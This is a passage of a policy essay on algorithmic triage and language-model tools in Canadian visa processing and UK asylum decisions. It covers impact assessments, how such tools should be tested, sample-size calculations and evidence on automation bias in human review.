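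2. The learned rules sort the rest into three tiers. Tier 1 is for applications of a kind that officers approve about 99% of the time. In the model for China, IRCC built Tier 3 around a refusal rate of 40%. Tier 2 takes whatever fits neither.
3. The software approves the eligibility of Tier 1 applicants, including whether they are likely to leave Canada on time. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision.
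4. Officers assess both eligibility and admissibility for everyone else.
5. As a quality check, officers also carry out a full manual review of a random 10% of the files that the model would have passed.

According to IRCC, the officer at step 3 can overturn the software's finding on eligibility. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, but its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, gives one example of a routine case: some applicants who have had permission to visit Canada in the past ten years. According to the briefing, the system makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster.

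In early figures from McEvenue and Mann, the model had sorted more than 160,000 applications and approved the eligibility of more than 55,000, about a third. Officers who checked a sample agreed with the model 99.5% of the time. Few of the approved visitors later had "adverse outcomes", a useful measure because it doesn't depend on another officer's opinion.

The tool's 99.5% agreement with officers is only slightly higher than the roughly 99% that a program would reach by approving every Tier 1 application, because officers nearly always approve applications of this kind. The figure also doesn't cover the other two-thirds of applicants. Officers already refused only about 1% of Tier 1 applications, so the tool can't have prevented many wrongful refusals. Unlike in the worked example, its main benefit is that it saves officers time.

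### The impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required IRCC to assess the system's effects with a scored questionnaire. IRCC published the result in January 2022, placing the system at level 2 of 4, for moderate and reversible effects. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the document in *Is This Not Enough?*, a University of Toronto study. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, but only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written answer.

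IRCC rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows the legislation. It also said the applicants were not particularly vulnerable, since the decision affects things like travel plans and meetings. Tao objects that some applicants want to visit family, and others need a visa to reach Canada and claim asylum.

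The assessment lists safeguards such as bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but much of this material is not public. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and praised the decision tree for its transparency. It also suggested trying more complex methods, but IRCC declined because they would be harder to explain. Tao reports that the review dates from 2018 and that IRCC published it only in January 2025.

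"Little to no impact" fairly describes the effect on applicants whose eligibility the software approves. For everyone else, the effect depends on whether they wait longer and whether officers treat them differently. According to the assessment, officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis. Tao points out that an officer who has to assess eligibility can still infer that the file isn't in Tier 1. This inference is slightly weaker because officers also manually review a sample of Tier 1 files for quality, but it would usually be correct.

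### What applicants wrote

Das and colleagues compared the assessment with applicants' own accounts. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, and the researchers read the three specifically about visitor visas, which held about 5% of the posts.

People in the first cluster tried to work out why officers had refused them. One described a friend who applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500. The refusal letter cited insufficient finances, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Others offered advice from their own cases, such as providing proof of property ownership or of leave from an employer.

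In the second cluster, applicants waiting for a decision compared the official processing times with their own and tried to predict when they would hear. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. Canada had already refused them once, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their later chances. In the third cluster, people wondered whether their nationality or a US visa would affect how quickly officers handled their applications.

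The researchers describe three asymmetries between IRCC and applicants. IRCC can explain the system's rules, but applicants have to guess them. IRCC presents the procedure as uniform, while applicants believe their nationality and the office handling their file matter. Delays that the assessment counts as moderate and reversible can make someone miss a wedding or lose a job offer.

The posts are good evidence of what applicants don't know and how waiting can harm them, but weak evidence about the triage. People with bad experiences are more likely to post, and Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative. Nobody in these discussions could tell which tier an application had been in. Officers made all the refusals, and the man with the layover might have received the same letter without the tool.

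Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that IRCC responded to the study by saying that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But an immigration lawyer quoted in the article says that applicants have no formal way to challenge the triage classification, and that the records they can obtain don't clearly show whether triage played a role. An applicant who suspects that the tool delayed her application therefore can't easily find out or formally object.

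### Is a slower queue a harm?

IRCC argues that triage helps everyone. Officers who no longer assess the simplest files have more time for the others. Applicants outside Tier 1 may therefore wait longer than Tier 1 applicants but still get an answer sooner than they would have without the tool. Complicated applications take longer in any system, and sending a file to an officer hardly penalizes the applicant, since officers assessed every file before 2018.

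This argument depends on how the office uses the time saved. Suppose that in the worked example an official needs 20 minutes for an easy file and 40 for a hard one. The easy files then take 20,000 hours a year and the hard ones about 26,700. Once the tool handles the easy files, the queue of hard files will not grow as long as the office keeps at least 26,700 hours for them, or 57% of the old total. If the office keeps more, applicants with hard files will wait less. If staff cuts or transfers leave fewer, they will wait longer.

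Since April 2021, a similar Canadian tool has approved the eligibility of some people applying for permanent residence as the spouse or partner of someone in Canada. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) reports that applications with automated approval took 7.7 months on average in 2022, while those that officers assessed manually took 9.5. IRCC had planned to move enough staff to the manual files to keep the two waits roughly equal. It knew that manual files were falling behind as it tried to meet its admission targets, but it had no plan to narrow the gap and did not monitor whether the tool had shortened the wait for everyone.

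The difference was greater for some nationalities. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual assessment, and those applicants waited twice as long for a decision. Applicants from India and South Korea received automated approvals more often and had shorter waits than average. The Auditor General of Canada acknowledges that conditions in particular countries may make applications more complex, but IRCC had not examined how much of the delay this explained.

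The audit shows that manual applicants waited longer than automated ones, but not whether they waited longer than they would have without the tool. It also didn't cover visitor visas. Those took 63 days on 30 September 2025 against a standard of 14, according to IRCC's *Processing Times and Service Delivery* (2025), but that figure combines the tiers.

Even if nobody waits longer than before, the tool may still sort people unfairly. Bellissimo Law Group, a Canadian immigration firm, warned Parliament that the system relies on data from past decisions, which may reflect bias. Suppose officers used to approve 99% of eligible applicants from one country and wrongly refused 3% of equally eligible applicants from another. The second group's approval rate would be at most 97%, too low for a 99% threshold. The software would never refuse anyone in the second group, but they would wait longer than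 the first group because of the officers' past prejudice.

How much a delay matters depends on the applicant. An extra month is a nuisance to a tourist, but for parents hoping to join their pregnant daughter for the birth, a visa that arrives afterward is not much better than a refusal. An authority should therefore include waiting time in the error limits it sets for each group, and let people with a deadline ask for an earlier decision.

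IRCC may already have the data to measure how much delay the triage causes. It sends a random 10% of otherwise routine files for manual review. Because the choice is random, those files should be no more complex on average than the other 90%. If they took, say, three weeks longer, the manual queue would be the cause. IRCC could then subtract those three weeks from the gap between Tier 1 and the other tiers to estimate how much of that gap comes from the applications themselves.

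## Test the tool before it affects real decisions

An authority can't set a threshold or enforce an error limit until it knows how the tool performs on its own kind of cases. It can find out through a sequence of tests, starting with the one least likely to harm anybody:

1. **Marked past cases.** The tool processes finished files, and people who have worked out the right answers mark its output.
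2. **Shadow running.** The tool processes live cases, but officials don't see its output and decide as usual.
3. **A controlled pilot.** Some officials use the tool on real cases while others work without it, and the authority compares their decisions.

If a summariser leaves out accounts of torture when tested on old transcripts, an agency can reject it without running a pilot. But good results on old files don't show how officials will use the summaries, so a tool that passes still needs the later tests.

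Departments also run *user acceptance testing*, in which future users try the software to see whether it suits their work. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer that both of the Home Office's asylum tools, ACS and APS, went through it (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). User acceptance testing does not replace marking, because a user who likes a summary may not notice what it leaves out.

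### Past decisions are a poor answer key

The easiest test compares the tool's output with what officials decided. Suppose officials got 6% of past cases wrong, roughly the Home Office's own figure. A perfect tool would disagree with them in those cases and score 94%, while a tool that copied every decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

The British government's in-house AI team, i.AI, has warned that if human work counts as 100% performance, no tool can ever do better. It advises deciding, before introducing a tool, whether to compare it with an expert or an average worker. The barristers quote this advice in their opinion for Open Rights Group.

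For a summariser, past decisions hardly work as an answer key at all. A refusal records the outcome of a case, not the facts that a good summary of the interview should contain. The official's written reasons help a little, but they cover only what that official noticed, and they may be hard to find. Of 102 cases that Tuckett's inspectors examined, officials had considered 11 under a streamlined process, and many of those files had no minute explaining the decision. (The Home Office replied that officials had recorded their reasons for these grants elsewhere in the casework system.)

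Someone therefore has to write a new answer key. For an asylum interview, it would list the material facts in the transcript, such as who harmed the applicant, when and why, whether she went to the police, and whether she could live safely in another part of the country. The markers should write the list before they see the summary, because a fluent summary could influence what they consider important. They then record whether each fact is present, distorted or missing in the summary, and look for statements that the transcript doesn't support.

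A search tool like APS is easier to score because the answer to a question about a country policy note is in the note. A specialist could write 300 questions with agreed answers. Some should have no answer in the notes, to test whether the tool reports that it found none.

### When markers disagree

Experienced caseworkers can do the marking, but they shouldn't belong to the team that built or bought the tool. Including lawyers who represent applicants would help, since they may notice different omissions. If the markers also receive officials' own notes in the same format, without knowing which are which, the test provides a human baseline.

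At least two people should mark each summary separately. Suppose that Anna and Ben mark 300 summaries for critical errors:

| | Ben finds an error | Ben finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna finds an error** | 12 | 9 |
| **Anna finds none** | 9 | 270 |

They agree on 282 summaries, or 94%. But each of them found errors in only 7%, so they would have agreed on about 87% even if they had picked their 21 summaries at random. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

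$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.54$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Anna and Ben agree on fewer than half of the 30 summaries in which at least one of them found an error.

A third, more senior marker should settle the other 18 after reading both sets of reasons. The authority should also report the result from before this step, because the error rate is 4% if it counts only errors that both markers found and 10% if it counts all of them. If many disputes concern the same question, such as whether a missing date is critical, the authority should rewrite the definition and give the markers a fresh batch.

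The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both markers missed. Suppose the third marker confirms all 30 errors. Ben found 12 of Anna's 21, or 57%. If he found the same share of all the errors, there were about 37, so both markers missed about seven. The real number is probably higher, because a careful reader is more likely to miss an omission that another careful reader has missed.

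A more direct check is to delete facts from some good summaries and count how many deletions the markers catch. The Home Office has reason to try this because its quality specialists did badly when senior caseworkers checked their marking.

### Long interviews

Besides a random sample of files, the test needs a separate set of difficult ones, chosen to expose particular weaknesses.

The barristers' opinion is a useful source of ideas for the difficult set. It cites research in which language models gave too much weight to the beginning and end of a text, misjudged which information was relevant, and struggled with ambiguity and with what a narrator implied. Most of these studies date from 2024 and tested older models, so their error rates may be out of date, but a tester can still check for each weakness. For example, the tester could move an account of an arrest from page 2 of a 50-page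 transcript to page 25 and run the tool on both versions. In another transcript, an applicant could say only that the guards "took me to the room again", having explained much earlier what happened in that room.

Automated checkers missed many omissions in the 2026 tests on medical notes, so an authority shouldn't rely on a second language model alone to mark the tool's output.

Asylum interviews are less orderly than most medical notes. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, reviewed Home Office interviews and found that officials followed no consistent approach, according to EIN, so a crucial fact can appear almost anywhere. Some accounts also span more than one transcript, since nearly 18% of the interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 needed a further interview. If an applicant corrects a date in the second interview, a summary of the first will contain the wrong date, and an official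 who compares the two dates may think she is lying. The difficult set should include cases like this.

Testers also need to know whether the tool works equally well for different people. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose which of two imaginary immigrants the United States should admit. They used 10,000 pairs, varying nine characteristics at random, including nationality, education and job, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. The models' preferences mostly resembled people's, but the models showed biases about nationality. GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had once entered the country illegally, whereas people were only about 29% less likely to choose them.

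This doesn't show that a summariser is biased, since choosing an immigrant is a different task and both models are old. But testers could use the same method on one transcript, changing only the applicant's name or the fluency of her answers and counting how many material facts appear in each summary. Changing her nationality would be less informative, because nationality can affect which facts matter.

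### Translation and transcription

Translation errors are unusually hard to catch, because the official often can't read the original and the applicant can't read the translation. BusinessLIVE's *Lost in translation* (2023) describes American asylum papers in which translation apps had turned names into months of the year, confused pronouns and got time frames wrong. One translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on, but people may have sent him those cases because they had already gone wrong.

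A longer version of the report, published by TRT World, describes a Brazilian man in immigration detention in California who could not read. He dictated his asylum application into a tablet, and an app translated it. His papers named the wrong city and state and had sentences reversed. The translator who later helped him believes these errors contributed to the failure of his first attempts to get released.

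These stories predate today's language models, which translate much better, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen now. But testers can learn from them to check names, dates, places, pronouns, and who did what to whom. Each language with many applicants also needs its own result, because developers have far more digitised text in English than in most other languages, and a good average over many languages is weak evidence of how well a tool translates Haitian Creole, for example.

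ACS's summaries depend on earlier steps. An interpreter usually translates the applicant's words, someone types up the recording, and ACS summarises the English text. The Home Office is also gradually introducing automated transcription, but the barristers know of no public figures on its accuracy. They point to American research in which speech recognition was less accurate for some racial groups.

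Errors accumulate at each step. If interpretation preserves 97% of the material facts, transcription 98% of those and the summary 95% of what remains, the official receives about 90%. A test that starts from the transcript will detect only the facts lost in the summary. For part of the sample, a marker who speaks the applicant's language should therefore write the list of facts from the audio recording.

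### How many marked cases are enough?

If a tool makes critical errors in a share *p* of cases, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 299, this is just under 5%. So if the markers find no critical errors in 299 random cases, the authority can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Lower limits need many more cases:

| To show that the error rate is below | Random cases needed, with no errors |
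|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the authority wants to allow one error and still show an error rate below 1%, it needs 473 cases. If it wants to allow two, it needs 628. It must choose the number of cases before the test starts, because otherwise it could keep adding cases after each failure until the tool passed by chance.

A test on 299 cases can also reject a good tool. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. An authority that expects a few errors should plan a larger test from the start.

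The result also depends on how many critical errors the markers catch. If they catch only half, 299 clean cases show that the true rate is below 2%, not 1%. If the limit applies separately to each of ten languages, the test needs 299 cases in each, or 2,990 altogether.

### Shadow running

Shadow running tests the tool under conditions that old files may not include, such as a new conflict, a revised policy note or a bad recording. It also allows a direct comparison with an official working on the same evidence without the tool.

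Suppose markers check the tool's summary and the official's own notes for all the material facts in 600 cases. Both are complete in 500 cases and both are incomplete in 40. Only the summary is incomplete in another 40, and only the notes are incomplete in the remaining 20. The summaries are therefore incomplete in 13% of cases and the notes in 10%. If the two were equally reliable, the 60 cases in which only one was incomplete should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then happen by chance less than one time in fifty, so the tool is probably worse.

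For a tool that flags suspicious files, the markers also have to investigate a random sample of the files it didn't flag. Otherwise nobody would know what the tool had missed, because officials may never have looked closely at those files.

Because the test uses live cases, a marker may notice that an official has overlooked something serious. Keeping quiet to protect the experiment would be hard to defend, so the marker should record the original result and then alert the office before the decision goes out.

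### A controlled pilot

A pilot tests the official and the tool together. The authority should choose at random which cases are decided with the tool, since otherwise the keenest officials may volunteer to use it, or the simplest cases may go to one group. It can randomize case by case, but then each official works sometimes with the tool and sometimes without it, and habits from one may carry over to the other. Randomly assigning each official to work only with or only without the tool avoids this but needs more cases, because one careless official can affect a whole group's results.

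To compare error rates *p*₁ without the tool and *p*₂ with it, each group, or *arm*, needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If officials without the tool are wrong in 6% of cases:

| Error rate with the tool | Cases needed in each arm |
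|---|---|
| 7% | 9,540 |
| 8% | 2,550 |
| 10% | 720 |
| 12% | 350 |

Detecting a rise from 6% to 8% therefore takes about 5,100 marked decisions in all. That rise would matter a great deal, since it means 20 more wrong decisions in every thousand. The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent. If each official were assigned to one arm and decided 20 cases, even a mild correlation (0.05) between decisions by the same official would nearly double the number of decisions needed.

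A trial that finds no difference in error rates hasn't shown that there is none. To show that the tool raises the error rate by at most one percentage point, an authority needs the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference to be below one point. If the true error rate is 6% in both arms, that takes about 8,850 cases in each arm. The Home Office's markers assessed 3,040 decisions in a year in its main units, so at that pace they would need almost six years to assess both arms.

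Few offices will run a pilot that large, which is a good reason to do the earlier tests thoroughly. Most faults in a summary don't change the outcome of the case, so markers can find a faulty summariser much sooner by counting missing facts than by counting wrong decisions.

### The Home Office's pilots

The Home Office piloted both of its asylum tools in 2024 and published a short evaluation the following April.

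| | ACS (interview summaries) | APS (country policy search) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Place | Two decision-making units | Two other units |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
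| Survey replies | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

ACS saved officials 23 minutes, or 32%, when reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. APS saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while officials wrote the decision. These times come from officials' own logs. The Home Office chose units that were available, not representative ones, and does not report assigning officials or cases at random. For APS, at least, the groups with and without the tool had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

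The pilots give reasonable evidence that the tools save time, but they don't show whether officials still read the whole transcript. Some users said ACS saved them little time because the summaries didn't indicate where in the transcript the information came from.

The opinion surveys are weaker evidence. The Home Office set aside the six replies from the second ACS phase as too few, so its percentages for ACS come from 26 people. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 65% would continue to use the tool, and 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Six people (23%) were "not fully confident" in the summaries. Another 34 users in the same phase as these 26 didn't reply, so between 6 and 40 of the 60 could have lacked full confidence.

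APS users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately, and 5%, or two people, were not. The barristers rightly object that this measures confidence instead of accuracy. The Home Office could have checked the answers against the notes. It has since said that specialists and the team that writes the notes are still testing APS.

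### The summaries that officials never saw

Technical specialists checked each ACS summary before any official received it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials decided those cases in the usual way.

This was a sensible way to protect applicants, but because a specialist had already screened the summaries, the pilot didn't test what happens when an official receives a bad one. Officials now use ACS under different conditions. In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his reply, also titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) mentioned quality checks, a planned feedback system and the requirement that officials read all the evidence, but he didn't mention a specialist checking each summary first.

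The missing 9% could easily matter. If one in four of those summaries would have misled an official who would otherwise have decided correctly, officials' error rate would rise from 6% to about 8%.

The specialists may also have missed some faulty summaries. If they caught two-thirds of them, 13.5% of all the summaries were faulty, including about 5% of those that officials received. The Home Office hasn't published how the specialists marked the summaries. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that nobody outside the department knows whether the 9% mainly involved certain nationalities, languages or complex cases.

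The Home Office could have protected applicants without losing this information. Specialists could have assessed the summaries but let officials use them all, recorded each official's decision, and corrected any mistakes before the decisions went out. Alternatively, the Home Office could have given officials the rejected summaries in an exercise using closed cases.

The tool may also have changed since the pilot. Open Rights Group's January 2026 paper names the underlying model as GPT-4, while *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) names it as GPT-4o. The difference may only be loose labelling, but if the Home Office did change the model, the pilot's 9% figure describes a different tool. Either way, 45 of 203 summaries failed in the later check, which suggests that 9% was too optimistic a forecast.

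### "No impact" on quality

In the evaluation, neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse. Reviewers checked a *dip sample*, a small selection of the finished decisions, and recorded the results in Calibre, the Home Office's quality system. A similar proportion of decisions was "sustained" with and without each tool. For ACS, none of the reasons reviewers gave for not sustaining a decision concerned the tool.

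The Home Office doesn't give the size of the dip samples or the proportions. If reviewers checked 50 decisions from each group, they would expect to find three wrong decisions at an error rate of 6% and four at 8%, which is too small a difference to tell the two rates apart.

Even a review of every logged ACS case would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 6% to 8%, mainly because the comparison group had only 95 cases. The error rate with the tool would have had to reach about 15% for the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If both groups had shown error rates of exactly 6%, the interval for the difference would still have run from about five percentage points better to five points worse. The result is therefore evidence against a very large rise in errors, but only weak evidence against a smaller one.

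According to the Home Office's evaluation, reviewers assessed the quality of the decisions. The barristers' objection to this measure depends on reading it as a comparison of outcomes, in which a similar proportion of cases ended the same way in both groups. In the footnote they cite, however, the Home Office says only that Calibre records the outcome of quality assessments. It doesn't define "sustained", but the natural reading is that the reviewer upheld the decision. The Home Office did compare outcomes as a separate check on whether the tools affected some groups differently. For ACS, it found no significant difference for the most common nationality and acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test other characteristics fully. The barristers consider it unacceptable to roll out the tools after such limited testing for bias.

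Their main point, that the Home Office should have measured whether the tools picked out the material facts, holds despite the misreading. A Calibre reviewer might notice that a decision overlooked a fact, but would have to compare the summary with the transcript to know that the tool caused the error. None of the recorded reasons concerned ACS, but this is weak reassurance unless the reviewers made that comparison, and the Home Office doesn't say that they did.

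The evaluation described the pilots as small and recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, followed by close monitoring and a larger evaluation. The problem is how the Home Office later used it. On 20 April 2026, a week before ACS went into operation, a minister answered an MP's question about benchmarks, validation and error rates. The answer, again titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), gave the numbers of logged cases and the 9% and 23% figures. It added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. That may mean the methods were suitable for a small pilot, but the comparison still used 95 cases, not 2,550.

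Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about the pilot evaluation requested under freedom of information law, partly because it related to the formulation of government policy (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). The Home Office has since said it plans to publish updated results for its AI tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. For the pilots, it would help just to know how many decisions the reviewers checked in each group and how many they sustained.

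## Make human review catch the tool's errors

Authorities usually respond to worries about a tool's mistakes by pointing out that a human makes the decision. How much protection this gives depends on what officials do when the tool is wrong. The ACS pilot couldn't measure that, because specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty.

### What review does to the error rate

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils by replacing them with something wrong. The final errors are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

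$$\text{final error} = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the tool's errors and spoils 2% of its right outputs.

| Tool's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer introduces | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

With a 5% tool, the reviewer catches most of the errors, yet the error rate falls only to 3.9%. With a 1% tool, review more than doubles the error rate. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which rearranges to

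$$e > \frac{w}{w+c}$$

For this reviewer, the break-even point is an error rate of 3.2%.

The break-even point changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant. When the same reviewer checks recommendations to refuse, each catch prevents a wrongful refusal and each spoiled output is only a wrongful grant, so review reduces harm if more than 0.3% of the recommendations are wrong. When the reviewer checks recommendations to grant, the harms are the other way round, and review reduces harm only if more than 25% are wrong. An office with limited time should therefore spend most of it on refusals. (Security checks are a separate matter, since a wrongful grant may then be the worse mistake.)

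A summary doesn't recommend a decision, so for a summarising tool *e* is the share of cases in which an official who trusted the summary would decide wrongly. Measuring *c* and *w* requires observing officials at work, because both depend on how much time officials have, how much they trust the tool and how easily they can check its output.

### An experiment with court files

When a creditor sues someone over a debt and that person doesn't respond, an American court can give the creditor a *default judgment* without hearing the other side. In Los Angeles, court attorneys first check that the creditor's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case, and the average case is about 55 pages long. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments that the court had granted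 to companies that buy old debts, and found that 4% should have failed outright. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that serious, and the court had rejected none of them.

The researchers built a language-model tool that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to the pages. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. They randomly chose which students used the tool. The answer key came from three people who had each marked every case independently.

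| Requirement | Tool alone | Students alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and suit filed in time | 87% | 78% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 89% | 85% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 92% | 88% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 98% | 97% | 99% |
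| Request consistent with the complaint | 93% | 90% | 91% |

The students with the tool were also about 26% faster. Averaged over the seven requirements, the error rate was 11.6% for students alone, 7.3% for the tool alone and 6.3% for students with the tool. The tool clearly helped the students, but it is less certain that they improved on its results, because the difference between 7.3% and 6.3% was not statistically significant.

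Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but the error rate fell by only one point, to 6.3%. By the formula, if students caught 60% of the mistakes, the ones they missed account for 2.9 points of that 6.3%. The other 3.4 points must be right answers that students changed to wrong ones, or nearly 4% of the tool's right answers.

Students sometimes relied on the tool when they shouldn't have. For each requirement, the researchers found only a few cases where a student accepted wrong advice on a question that someone without the tool had answered correctly. The gains from correct advice were larger than the losses from these errors.

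Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid papers. When students rejected a debtor's address, they were right 57% of the time with the tool and 34% without it. But students with the tool found 12 of the 19 real address defects, one fewer than students without it. They did much better at spotting requests that didn't match the complaint, finding 17 of 18, compared with 11 for students without the tool.

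These results are encouraging for tools that check documents against a list. The answers were in the file, and a student could confirm a date in seconds by following the link. An asylum official has no similarly quick way to check whether an applicant is telling the truth. The students also had more than twice as long per case as court staff. They used the tool for only one session, so the experiment can't show whether they would have become careless after six months. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

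### Do officials trust the tool too much?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly can't do.

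His examples include both too much trust in a tool and too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, so their *c* in the formula was low. Judges in several American jurisdictions had a high *w* because they often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention.

Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts blame for its errors from the managers who chose it to the officials who use it. He argues that if officials must often override a tool, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval before they adopt the tool.

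Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first among airline pilots. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an *omission error*, the official overlooks a problem because the tool didn't raise it, as can happen when a summary leaves out an arrest. In a *commission error*, the official follows wrong advice, such as a false "high risk" score.

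Studies of government work have found less automation bias than older research would suggest. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. They used a written evaluation and a numerical prediction that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to follow it, perhaps because a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had just been in the news.

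The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, and someone can defer too much to both, so they don't show that the civil servants checked the algorithm's advice well. In the second experiment, people also followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, which is called *selective adherence*. They were more likely to act on a low prediction if the teacher had a Moroccan name. This pattern did not recur among the civil servants.

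In the study *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers who tested a mock crime-prediction system trusted its advice when it agreed with their own judgment, and explaining the advice made no difference. Such officers may correct a faulty tool, but they may also ignore a good one when it contradicts a prejudice.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments on professionals, from the European Commission's research centre. The researchers had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a model that used gender and nationality, others from a model that ignored both, and they were told which kind they had. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether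 or not it was biased.

The warning evidently didn't make people more careful. But the biased model was also more accurate, at about 91% against 85%, and participants earned more if they picked applicants who performed well. Some may have knowingly put accuracy ahead of fairness, which is a different problem from failing to notice the bias. In later interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

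Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their own work.

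### Evidence from real decisions

Field trials are rarer, and the best one contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Green. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied American child protection workers who had to decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of 4,681 reports, some teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of later entering foster care. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

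The workers didn't simply follow the score. They investigated more of the children who were in real danger, but not more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score freed them from searching through family history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have worked less well. (That is a calculation, because the agency could not legally let the algorithm decide.)

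A trial in a Wisconsin court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field test of risk scores on judicial decisions, had less impressive results. It covered 1,891 cases. The court followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but the scores made no significant difference to either kind of error. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part and saw the score in alternate cases. They argue that people rely more on a tool they see constantly, so a trial like this may understate how much they would rely on it after a full rollout. This is a prediction from a mathematical model, but it is a good reason to repeat the test once officials use a tool every day.

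Officials also differ in how well they override a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. An office could therefore study its own overrides and tell officials which facts have justified overriding the tool.

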